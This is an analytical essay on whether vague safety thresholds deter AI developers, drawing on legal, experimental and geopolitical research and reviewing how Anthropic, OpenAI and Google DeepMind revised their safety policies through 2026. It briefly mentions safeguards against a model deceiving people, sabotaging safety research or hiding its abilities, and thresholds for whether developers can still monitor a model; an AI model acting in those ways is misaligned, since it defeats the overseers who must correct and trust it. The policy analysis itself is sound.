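Even a perfect evaluator only raises the chance of detection. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators. That would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators after an embarrassing report, but deterrence would still depend on what the government did with their findings.

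## Does a vague threshold restrain better than a clear one?

A vague threshold can keep a developer further from danger than a clear one, but only if it is moderately vague and someone else decides when the developer has crossed it. If the threshold is too vague, it doesn't restrain the developer at all.

Governments and companies can be vague about where the line is, as in a rule against "unreasonable" risk, or about what will happen to anyone who crosses it. They can also hide how far their own capabilities have advanced, so that others can't tell whether they have crossed the line. People call all three "strategic ambiguity", but they affect incentives differently.

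### A line in an unknown place

Suppose the state in the running example is certain to respond and the developer still loses 50 points if it crosses the line, but the state has said only that the line is near 100. The developer thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere within s points of 100. The arithmetic is the same as for a test that can be wrong by up to s points, because in both cases the developer doesn't know exactly how far it can safely go.

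If s is 10, the developer therefore stops at 90, the highest level that is certain to be safe. As s grows, that level falls, while going to 130 is still worth 80.

| Line is within this distance of 100 | Payoff at the safe edge | Payoff at 130 | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 | 80 | Stops at 100 |
| 10 points | 90 | 80 | Stops at 90 |
| 20 points | 80 | 80 | Indifferent between 80 and 130 |
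| 25 points | 75 | 80 | Goes to 130 |

Up to 20 points of vagueness, each added point makes the developer stop one point earlier. Beyond that, staying safe means giving up so much that the developer prefers to cross the line and accept the penalty. With a larger penalty, the threshold can be vaguer and still restrain the developer. If the penalty were 100, the developer would stop at 60 even if the line could be anywhere within a 40-point range.

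The state could get the same result by announcing a clear line at 90. The developer would again stop there, and crossing would leave it 10 points worse off. Vagueness is therefore most useful when the state can't openly set the lower line, perhaps because the industry would fight a stated limit of 90 but accept a rule against unreasonable risk.

Developers may also read the same vague rule differently. Suppose three of them think the line is within 5, 15 and 25 points of 100, respectively. The first stops at 95, the second stops at 85 and the third goes to 130. A clear line would have stopped all three at 100, so vagueness restrains the first two more but does not restrain the third at all.

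These calculations assume that the state punishes without warning. If officials first ask a developer to step back, the developer can advance one point at a time until they ask. This is part of why gray areas encourage small steps. A regulator that wants to be fair will usually give a warning, and so lose much of the benefit of a vague threshold.

### What decides between too much caution and too little

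Lawyers have long had to deal with standards such as "reasonable care", whose meaning a company may learn only in court. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed how a company responds. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway gains B(x) from operating at a level of risk x, and its neighbours can expect to lose L(x). If F(x) is the chance that a court finds the risk too high and makes the railway pay for all the damage, its expected payoff is

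B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Suppose the railway is at the level of risk that is best for society as a whole. Whether it gains by taking a little more depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

The first term represents the incentive to take more risk, because the railway may escape liability and so expects to pay for only part of any extra damage. The second represents the incentive to be cautious, because each small reduction in risk lowers the chance of having to pay anything. The railway takes too much risk if the first term is larger and too little if the second is. The two don't generally cancel out, even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

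The most important condition is the size of the penalty for a slight violation. In the running example, a developer loses a flat 50 for exceeding the line, even by one point, so it stops at 90 when the line could be anywhere from 90 to 110. Suppose it instead loses 1.25 for every point by which it exceeds the line. If it knows the line is at 100, it stops there, because each further point would lose it 1.25 and gain it only 1. But if the line could be anywhere from 90 to 110, it goes on to 106. At 106 the chance that it is over the line reaches 80 percent, so the expected loss from going further, 80 percent of 1.25 per point, equals the gain of 1.

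A vague threshold therefore restrains better when the penalty for crossing it is a halt or the loss of a licence than when it is a fine that starts small and grows. It also encourages more caution when the places the line might be are close together, because each step then adds more risk of crossing it. Calfee and Craswell found that risk aversion also increases caution.

In *Legal Error*, a review of this research, Schwartz (1998) concludes that the incentive to be too careful will generally outweigh the incentive to take too little care, unless judges' views differ very widely. But he also describes an objection by the legal scholars Kahan and Grady, who argue that careless people should pay only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a court wants a cricket ground to have an eleven-foot fence, and the owner builds a ten-foot one. The owner should not have to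 pay for harm from a ball that would have cleared eleven feet anyway. Under this rule, a slight violation costs very little, and uncertainty can only make people less careful.

The result also changes if the actor has only two options. A developer choosing the size of a training run can stay further below the threshold to be safe, but one deciding whether to release a finished model often can't. For that second developer, a vague rule has the same effect as an inaccurate test. Mistakes in either direction reduce the difference in risk between complying and crossing the threshold, so vagueness can only weaken deterrence.

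Schwartz found almost no evidence about how often courts make such errors or how people respond to them. The theory shows what to look for in a rule, but it can't predict how cautious a real company will be.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The evidence is better on a related problem, in which several parties share a danger and don't know how much restraint will avert it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, without telling them that the experiment was about climate change.

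The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost money, usually €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, which ensured that nobody left the experiment in debt.

Before contributing, each student proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. In the uncertain versions, a spinning wheel then set the threshold, the loss or both. Ten groups played each version.

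| Chips needed | Loss for each member | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, they nearly always met it. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had contributed much less than promised. When they didn't know the threshold, 16 of the 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four had a 7 to 20 percent chance of avoiding it, but none did.

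When the threshold was known, 98 percent of the students contributed at least what they had pledged. When it was unknown, they pledged slightly more on average, but about four in five contributed less than they had pledged. They were using their pledges to encourage others to contribute.

A known threshold helped because it gave each student a good reason to keep a promise and to expect others to do the same. An equal share of the 150 chips was 15 each, which cost €6. A student who believed that the other nine would contribute 135 chips could save €15 by adding the last 15. Everyone could see that the others had the same reason to contribute, so it was reasonable to trust them.

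When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the usual payment, but the chip cost €1. Each chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the group would have done best to contribute 200, but no member had a selfish reason to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold a group should be able to tolerate. If the possible thresholds span 10 chips, each chip in that range is worth €1.55 to the person who buys it, which is more than it costs. Once the range exceeds 15.8 chips, a chip is worth less than it costs, and at 20 chips it is worth only €0.80.

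| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Members who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, only one group had any chance, at 7 percent. The results in the first and last rows are identical to those from 2012 and may come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication. Still, the sharp change between 145–155 and 140–160 is just where the theory predicts. The students played once for small stakes, while real negotiators have longer to build trust and more to lose.

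An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups in such experiments cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

As with the vague line in the running example, the range of possible thresholds is wide, so each further step changes the risk very little. But the experiments differ from a line that a state enforces against a developer in two ways. First, nobody doubts that the loss will follow if the group falls short, so the threat is credible. Second, the loss falls on everyone, including those who did their part, whereas a state can limit punishment to the developer that crossed the line. A developer facing a state can therefore protect itself by stopping, whatever its rivals do.

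The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how vague a state should be towards a single developer. They are more useful for understanding rivals that share a danger, because nobody knows the level at which AI would become catastrophic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms both know where the danger begins, which helps them pace themselves. If real developers are as unsure as the students who were given a range of 100 to 200, fear of a disaster may do little to restrain them, even if they all take it seriously.

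For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg propose adding a penalty that people impose. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't join. For AI, an agreed line with a penalty could similarly give rivals a known threshold when the real one is unknown. It would help them coordinate even if its exact position were somewhat arbitrary.

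### An uncertain response

In the 2012 experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was much more than the cost of a student's share of the chips, so the students knew the loss would be large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

A government that threatens "serious consequences" usually leaves more open than that. If the developer in the running example thinks the penalty could be anything from 30 to 70 points, it expects to lose 50 by crossing and stops at 100. If it thinks the penalty is equally likely to be 50 or nothing, it expects to lose 25 and goes to 130. Vagueness about a penalty greatly weakens deterrence once developers see a serious chance of no penalty, but has little effect while they all expect a substantial one.

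Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", the basis of brinkmanship, involves a different kind of uncertainty. Even if nobody expects a state to choose war, it can still threaten to create a risk of war.

Suppose a rival would gain 30 points by crossing a line at a state's expense, and a war would do 1,000 points of harm to the state and 2,000 to the rival. The state would never start a war to avoid losing 30 points. But it could put its forces on alert for as long as the rival stays over the line. If the alert brings a 2 percent chance of accidental war each month, the rival loses an average of 40 points in a month, which is more than it gained by crossing. The state loses an average of 20, which is less than it would lose by accepting the crossing. The state can therefore credibly threaten an alert even though it couldn't credibly threaten a war. The American naval quarantine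 of Cuba in 1962 put pressure on the Soviet Union partly in this way, since a clash at sea could have escalated against both leaders' wishes.

This kind of threat doesn't depend on vagueness, since it would still work if both sides knew that the chance of war was exactly 2 percent a month. A leader who says that "all options are on the table" is being vague, but has created no such risk and remains free to do nothing. The side that creates the risk also faces it, and twenty months of alerts at 2 percent a month would add up to about a one-in-three chance of war.

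The idea applies most naturally to states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, because a cyberattack on a data centre could lead to retaliation that neither government had planned. A regulator that imposes fines creates no comparable risk of unplanned escalation.

### American policy on Taiwan

American policy on Taiwan is the best-known case of vagueness about a response. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of that year, it supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and regards any attempt to decide the island's future by force or embargo as a matter of grave concern, but the act doesn't commit it to fight.

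When Chinese officials asked in 1995 what the United States would do if China attacked Taiwan, Joseph Nye, then a senior Pentagon official, replied that nobody knew, because it would depend on the circumstances. The following March, during Chinese missile tests near the island, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

The main argument for this policy is that the United States wants to influence two governments at once. It wants China to expect American intervention, so that China doesn't attack. But it wants Taiwan to be less sure of American help, so that Taiwan spends enough on its own defence and doesn't provoke a war by declaring independence. Economists call the second concern moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear some of the consequences.

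*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* develops this argument in a formal model. Neutrality invites Chinese aggression, and a firm promise of protection leads Taiwan to do less for itself. The strategy that deters best leaves the odds of American intervention unknown. This kind of ambiguity is named after Daniel Ellsberg, who studied how people choose when they don't know the odds. Many prepare for the worst. If the chance of intervention could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, a cautious China prepares for 80 and a cautious Taiwan for 20. If the United States announced that the chance was 50 percent, both would plan for 50, which would deter China less and encourage Taiwan more.

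The argument depends on both governments being cautious about what they don't know. An optimistic Chinese leader who wanted to attack might assume 20 percent. Critics of the policy fear something close to this. In 2020 Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the United States should say openly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. They thought ambiguity was unlikely to deter an increasingly powerful Chinese military. A clear pledge would also make it harder for an American president to back down.

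Supporters of ambiguity reply that a pledge to defend Taiwan could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, especially if China took it as support for Taiwanese independence. It could also commit the United States to a war it might not want when the time came. As president, Joe Biden said four times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said that the policy had not changed. This probably made Beijing less sure that the United States would stay out, but also made official American statements harder to interpret.

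China has not invaded Taiwan since the policy began, which is consistent with the case for ambiguity but doesn't prove it. For much of that time China lacked the ships and aircraft to invade, and a war would have damaged its economy. Nobody can observe what China would have done if the United States had made a clear promise or none.

A state that sets an AI threshold doesn't usually have this reason to be vague. It wants developers to expect punishment if they cross it, and it seldom wants a third party to believe that the punishment won't come. An exception might be a state that protects an ally's AI industry from sabotage, because the ally might take more risks if it were sure of that protection.

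### Hiding how far one has come

An actor can also be vague about its own capability. A state that refuses inspections may have dangerous weapons, or it may have none and want others to think it does. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes conditions in which inspections make the world more dangerous, contrary to the assumption behind many provisions of arms control treaties.

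In the model, a small power decides whether to try to build advanced weapons, and a big power decides whether to attack it. The big power may be a dove that won't attack, a hawk that will attack in any case, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is weak. There is also a small chance that the small power is reckless and might share its weapons with terrorists.

Suppose the small power would lose 50 points in an attack if it is unarmed and 10 if it is armed. It gives up 18 points to run a weapons programme, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the big power can see what the small power has, it attacks with a probability of 70 percent if the small power is unarmed and 35 percent if it is armed. The programme then reduces the small power's expected loss from attack by about 25 points, which is more than the 18 it gives up, so the programme is worth having.

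If the big power can't see whether the small power is armed, it is equally likely to attack either way. Weapons then limit the damage from an attack but don't deter one, so the programme is worth having only if an attack is more than about 56 percent likely. A small power that can rely on doubt has less need of weapons. These numbers are illustrative, but the model shows more generally that the small power always tries to arm under full disclosure, while one that isn't reckless may not under full ambiguity.

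Both sides can gain from ambiguity if weapons are expensive enough that it substantially discourages the small power from building them. If weapons are cheap, the small power builds them anyway, and an opportunist would rather know whether it is armed. Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a state that turns out to be armed.

Baliga and Sjöström's main examples are Iraq and Israel. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. That doubt helped bring about the 2003 invasion. Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons may allow it to deter enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

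Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Whether it makes sense for the state to hide its strength depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

If states threaten to sabotage advanced AI projects, a government that is behind might similarly refuse inspections so that rivals overestimate its progress. Forcing it to reveal its weakness could make it hurry to catch up. But a government would want capable AI for its economy anyway, unlike a weapon built only for protection, so rivals' doubt about its progress would probably reduce its effort much less than in the model.

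### Precise and flexible triggers for AI

A vague threshold gives a developer reason to stay well below the line if an outside judge decides where it falls. If the developer is the judge, it can choose the reading it prefers. When the line could be anywhere from 90 to 110, a developer that fears a strict regulator stops at 90, but one that applies the rule to itself can go to 110 and sincerely say that it has complied.

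American tax law shows how this can happen even when an outside authority has the last word. Raskolnikov (2017) argues in *Probabilistic Compliance* that lawyers gradually interpret vague rules more leniently. Their clients press them to approve cheaper ways of complying, and each interpretation that becomes common makes the next one easier to defend. A regulator can resist this by clarifying the rule or by repeating that its meaning is still uncertain.

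One of his examples concerns American companies that move their legal home abroad to pay less tax. Congress exempted them from a penalty if they had "substantial business activities" in the new country. The tax authorities took ten years and three attempts to define the phrase. The first rule listed factors, gave examples and set a level of activity that would certainly qualify. The second listed factors without explanation. The third required 25 percent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country.

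Raskolnikov also ran simulations in which clearer rules generally led companies to take positions that were more likely to be lawful. He notes that simulations aren't proof, and the result doesn't contradict Calfee and Craswell's, because a company can be more likely to comply with a rule while being further from what is best for society. An AI developer writes and interprets its own safety policy and can often keep the evidence to itself, so the pressure towards lenient readings is at least as strong as with a tax rule, and the check on them is weaker.

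Supporters of precise triggers can therefore argue that nobody can punish a breach unless outsiders can recognise it. Precise triggers also let a developer know when it is safe from punishment, and they help rivals coordinate, as a known threshold did for the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

Supporters of flexibility, which Anthropic has since built into its responses, can reply that nobody yet knows how to measure the most worrying capabilities well. A precise trigger has to refer to something testers can count, such as a score or an amount of computing power, and the developer can then improve its model in ways the trigger doesn't count. The number may also be wrong, or become wrong as the technology changes. A flexible rule lets reviewers respond to evidence the drafters didn't anticipate, such as a model that scores 99 on the test but does something alarming during training.

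The case for flexibility is much stronger when the reviewers are independent. Most of its advantages depend on good judgement, which a company is badly placed to exercise when deciding whether to halt its own product. Precision matters most when the developer decides for itself, but that is also when the developer has the most influence over the number chosen.

A policy can also be precise about one step and flexible about the next. For example, a score of 85 could automatically require an outside review, and the reviewers could then decide whether the model was too dangerous to develop further. The developer couldn't avoid the review by reinterpreting the rule, and it would have to plan for the possibility that the reviewers would be strict. The reviewers' discretion would need some limits, because a developer that expects to be punished even if it is careful has less reason to be careful.

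Any extra caution would probably fade as the reviewers made decisions. Suppose the developer at first thinks the reviewers' line is within 10 points of 100 and stops at 90. After several published decisions, it knows the line to within 2 points and moves up to 98. If the reviewers want developers to stay at 90, they will eventually have to set a clearer, lower line.

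## What have AI developers done as their own thresholds came near?

As their models came near the thresholds they had set, AI developers usually added safeguards before they were sure they had to. They also loosened several rules shortly before those rules would have applied, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have had models close to their own thresholds.

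### Anthropic's first policy and its revisions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and placed the models of the time at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of the listed tasks testing for early signs of self-replication.

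Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't yet meet the safety requirements. It allowed that better defences against biological weapons might justify weaker safeguards, but ruled out using equally dangerous models at other companies as a justification, because that would lead to a race to the bottom.

Anthropic loosened some of these rules in an October 2024 revision. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the self-replication threshold became a "checkpoint" that required more testing instead of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that a model at that level didn't need ASL-3 protection. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety buffer, since testers couldn't say how large it should be, and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. The same revision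 added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

Anthropic admitted at the time that it had not fully kept to the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Few companies volunteer such details, and doing so makes Anthropic's claim that it was learning from experience more believable. But Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by allowing more time for them.

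In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise, made in 2023, to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It said that thresholds don't fall neatly into levels and that the promise would add unnecessary complexity. Seven weeks later it released its first model under ASL-3 protections.

### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it.

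This rule works like a safety buffer, because an unclear test result is enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that turning the safeguards on early makes releases simpler, because the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

The safeguards included software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy about 5 to 10 percent of its employees. It later described the overall burden as reasonable.

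Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed that security standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded every insider who was either sophisticated or working for a government, so it no longer covered a skilled engineer who decided to steal the weights for personal reasons.

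Anthropic said the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick to defeat the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, though a single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether the change saved the company from a delay, because they don't know whether it would have met the older standard by the release date.

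### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge to pause

Each version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to 2.2 kept the commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only under certain conditions that depend on competitors |
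| If rivals are careless | No excuse for a dangerous model | A reason not to stop alone |
| Safeguards for future levels | Specific measures, to be defined in advance | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements | Public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as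 "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Competition also played a large part. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

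Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic can point out that it had always called the policy a living document and had set out a procedure for changing it. But this also means that the original promise was never firm, because the company could change it with the approval of its own board.

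Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will hold back such a model until it has a strong safety argument. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. In that case it will at least match their safeguards.

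Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The first also stops applying when Anthropic loses its lead, so Anthropic is free to continue once its rivals catch up. The second resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, where developers take precautions with those who do the same, but here a single careless rival releases Anthropic from its promise.

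The new promise is weaker than the old one but more credible, because Anthropic would give up much less by keeping it. The company would never have to let a careless rival overtake it.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not reach the lower of its two existing thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. The new threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is close to the old upper one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. This is probably harder to reach, because research also depends on computing power.

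Anthropic didn't save much work by making the change, though the timing looks convenient. Under the old rule, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger that the model might pursue aims of its own. It was already writing reports on that danger for its newest models, and version 3.0 requires broader risk reports every three to six months.

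### Clauses about competitors

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, all three companies had reserved the option to relax their safeguards if a rival lacked similar ones. Anthropic added a footnote in October 2024 saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of the safeguards in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

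In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

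A clause like this could deter a rival that expects to lose its advantage once others respond, as in the example with two developers. But the rival most likely to trigger the clause is one that doesn't care about losing its advantage, and then the least careful company leads the careful ones to lower their standards. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect if OpenAI applies them honestly.

None of the three companies is publicly known to have used its clause to lower a safeguard. Anthropic's version 3.0 went further than these clauses by making competitors' conduct part of its main commitment, not just an exception.

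### OpenAI's "High" ratings and the complaint in California

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. The revision removed persuasion from the list, so a model's ability to persuade people no longer triggered any safeguard under the framework.

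In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer for its user, as High for biological and chemical risk. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions. On 5 February 2026 it did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for cybersecurity risk.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance, Fortune (2026) reported. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop a model with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

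OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which required the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune reported, and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

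OpenAI's reading may be what its drafters meant, but the company published the clarification alongside the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards, so nobody could have relied on it beforehand. Long-range autonomy was also a poor condition for a firm rule. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had listed it among capabilities that needed more research and had not given it High and Critical thresholds like those for cybersecurity.

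As far as is publicly known, California's attorney general has not acted on the complaint, so the wording's meaning remains unsettled. The case shows that a company can declare a threshold reached and still dispute what it has to do next.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before.

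Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face had both made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. For two weeks it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, with little human direction. This closely matches the definition OpenAI published in April 2025, so the company doesn't seem to have raised the threshold to avoid crossing it.

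OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The new protections included stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions of the model (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI limited who could use the strongest cyber functions and warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 percent (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

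These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI had defined its promised response much less precisely than the threshold. In April 2025 it had said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it had not said what those safeguards would be. When Astra came near the threshold, the company had to decide which safeguards were adequate, build them and judge whether it had succeeded. It released the model less than four weeks after the first announcement.

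OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during those weeks, as Constantin's title indicates. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A company may have good reasons to reorganise its staff or improve its rules, but outsiders find it harder to check whether it has kept a commitment when both change just as the commitment comes due.

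### Google DeepMind's alert levels

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level in its framework as a safety buffer. A model that reaches the alert level doesn't automatically need the full safeguards, but the company has to test it further and prepare a response. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the one for chemical and biological weapons. It added precautions in both cases without concluding that the model had crossed a critical level.

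Google DeepMind can use its separate alert level to tell outsiders that a model is close to a threshold, even when it can't yet say whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI handled similar uncertainty by applying the higher level's safeguards early, which gives more protection if the model turns out to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's approach leaves the company more room for judgement, as its first framework did in 2024.

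Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking the openness pledges it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google, which had described the early release as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments. The two sides disagreed partly about when a model counts as released, which is another definition that a developer can interpret in its own favor.

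Google DeepMind also tightened its framework in September 2025, adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation a few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies had studied much the same technology and reached opposite conclusions, so at least one of the changes must have had some cause besides growing knowledge of the danger.

### Pauses in late 2026

Some of the most expensive restraint has followed incidents, not just models reaching thresholds. In September 2026, after Astra's release, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company said a model now had to pass a safety review before each stage, from research to use by employees to public release. It also said it had cut off live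 internet access during frontier training and that the new requirements were slowing its releases.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that the whole industry adopt shared thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI gave this as a reason for common rules. The first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it would probably miss some abilities that a model gains from later training or longer reasoning, so the other tests OpenAI wants to use alongside it would matter a great deal.

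On the same day, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had given up its pledge to pause nine months earlier, and had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy didn't require it. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

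A company that pauses general release loses sales, but it can still train models and use them internally, so it may lose little ground in research. It also isn't clear that any threshold in the policy required this pause. Anthropic may therefore be more willing to hold back than version 3.0 suggested, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so or for how long.

Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing despite real short-term harm to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

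### How outsiders have scored the companies

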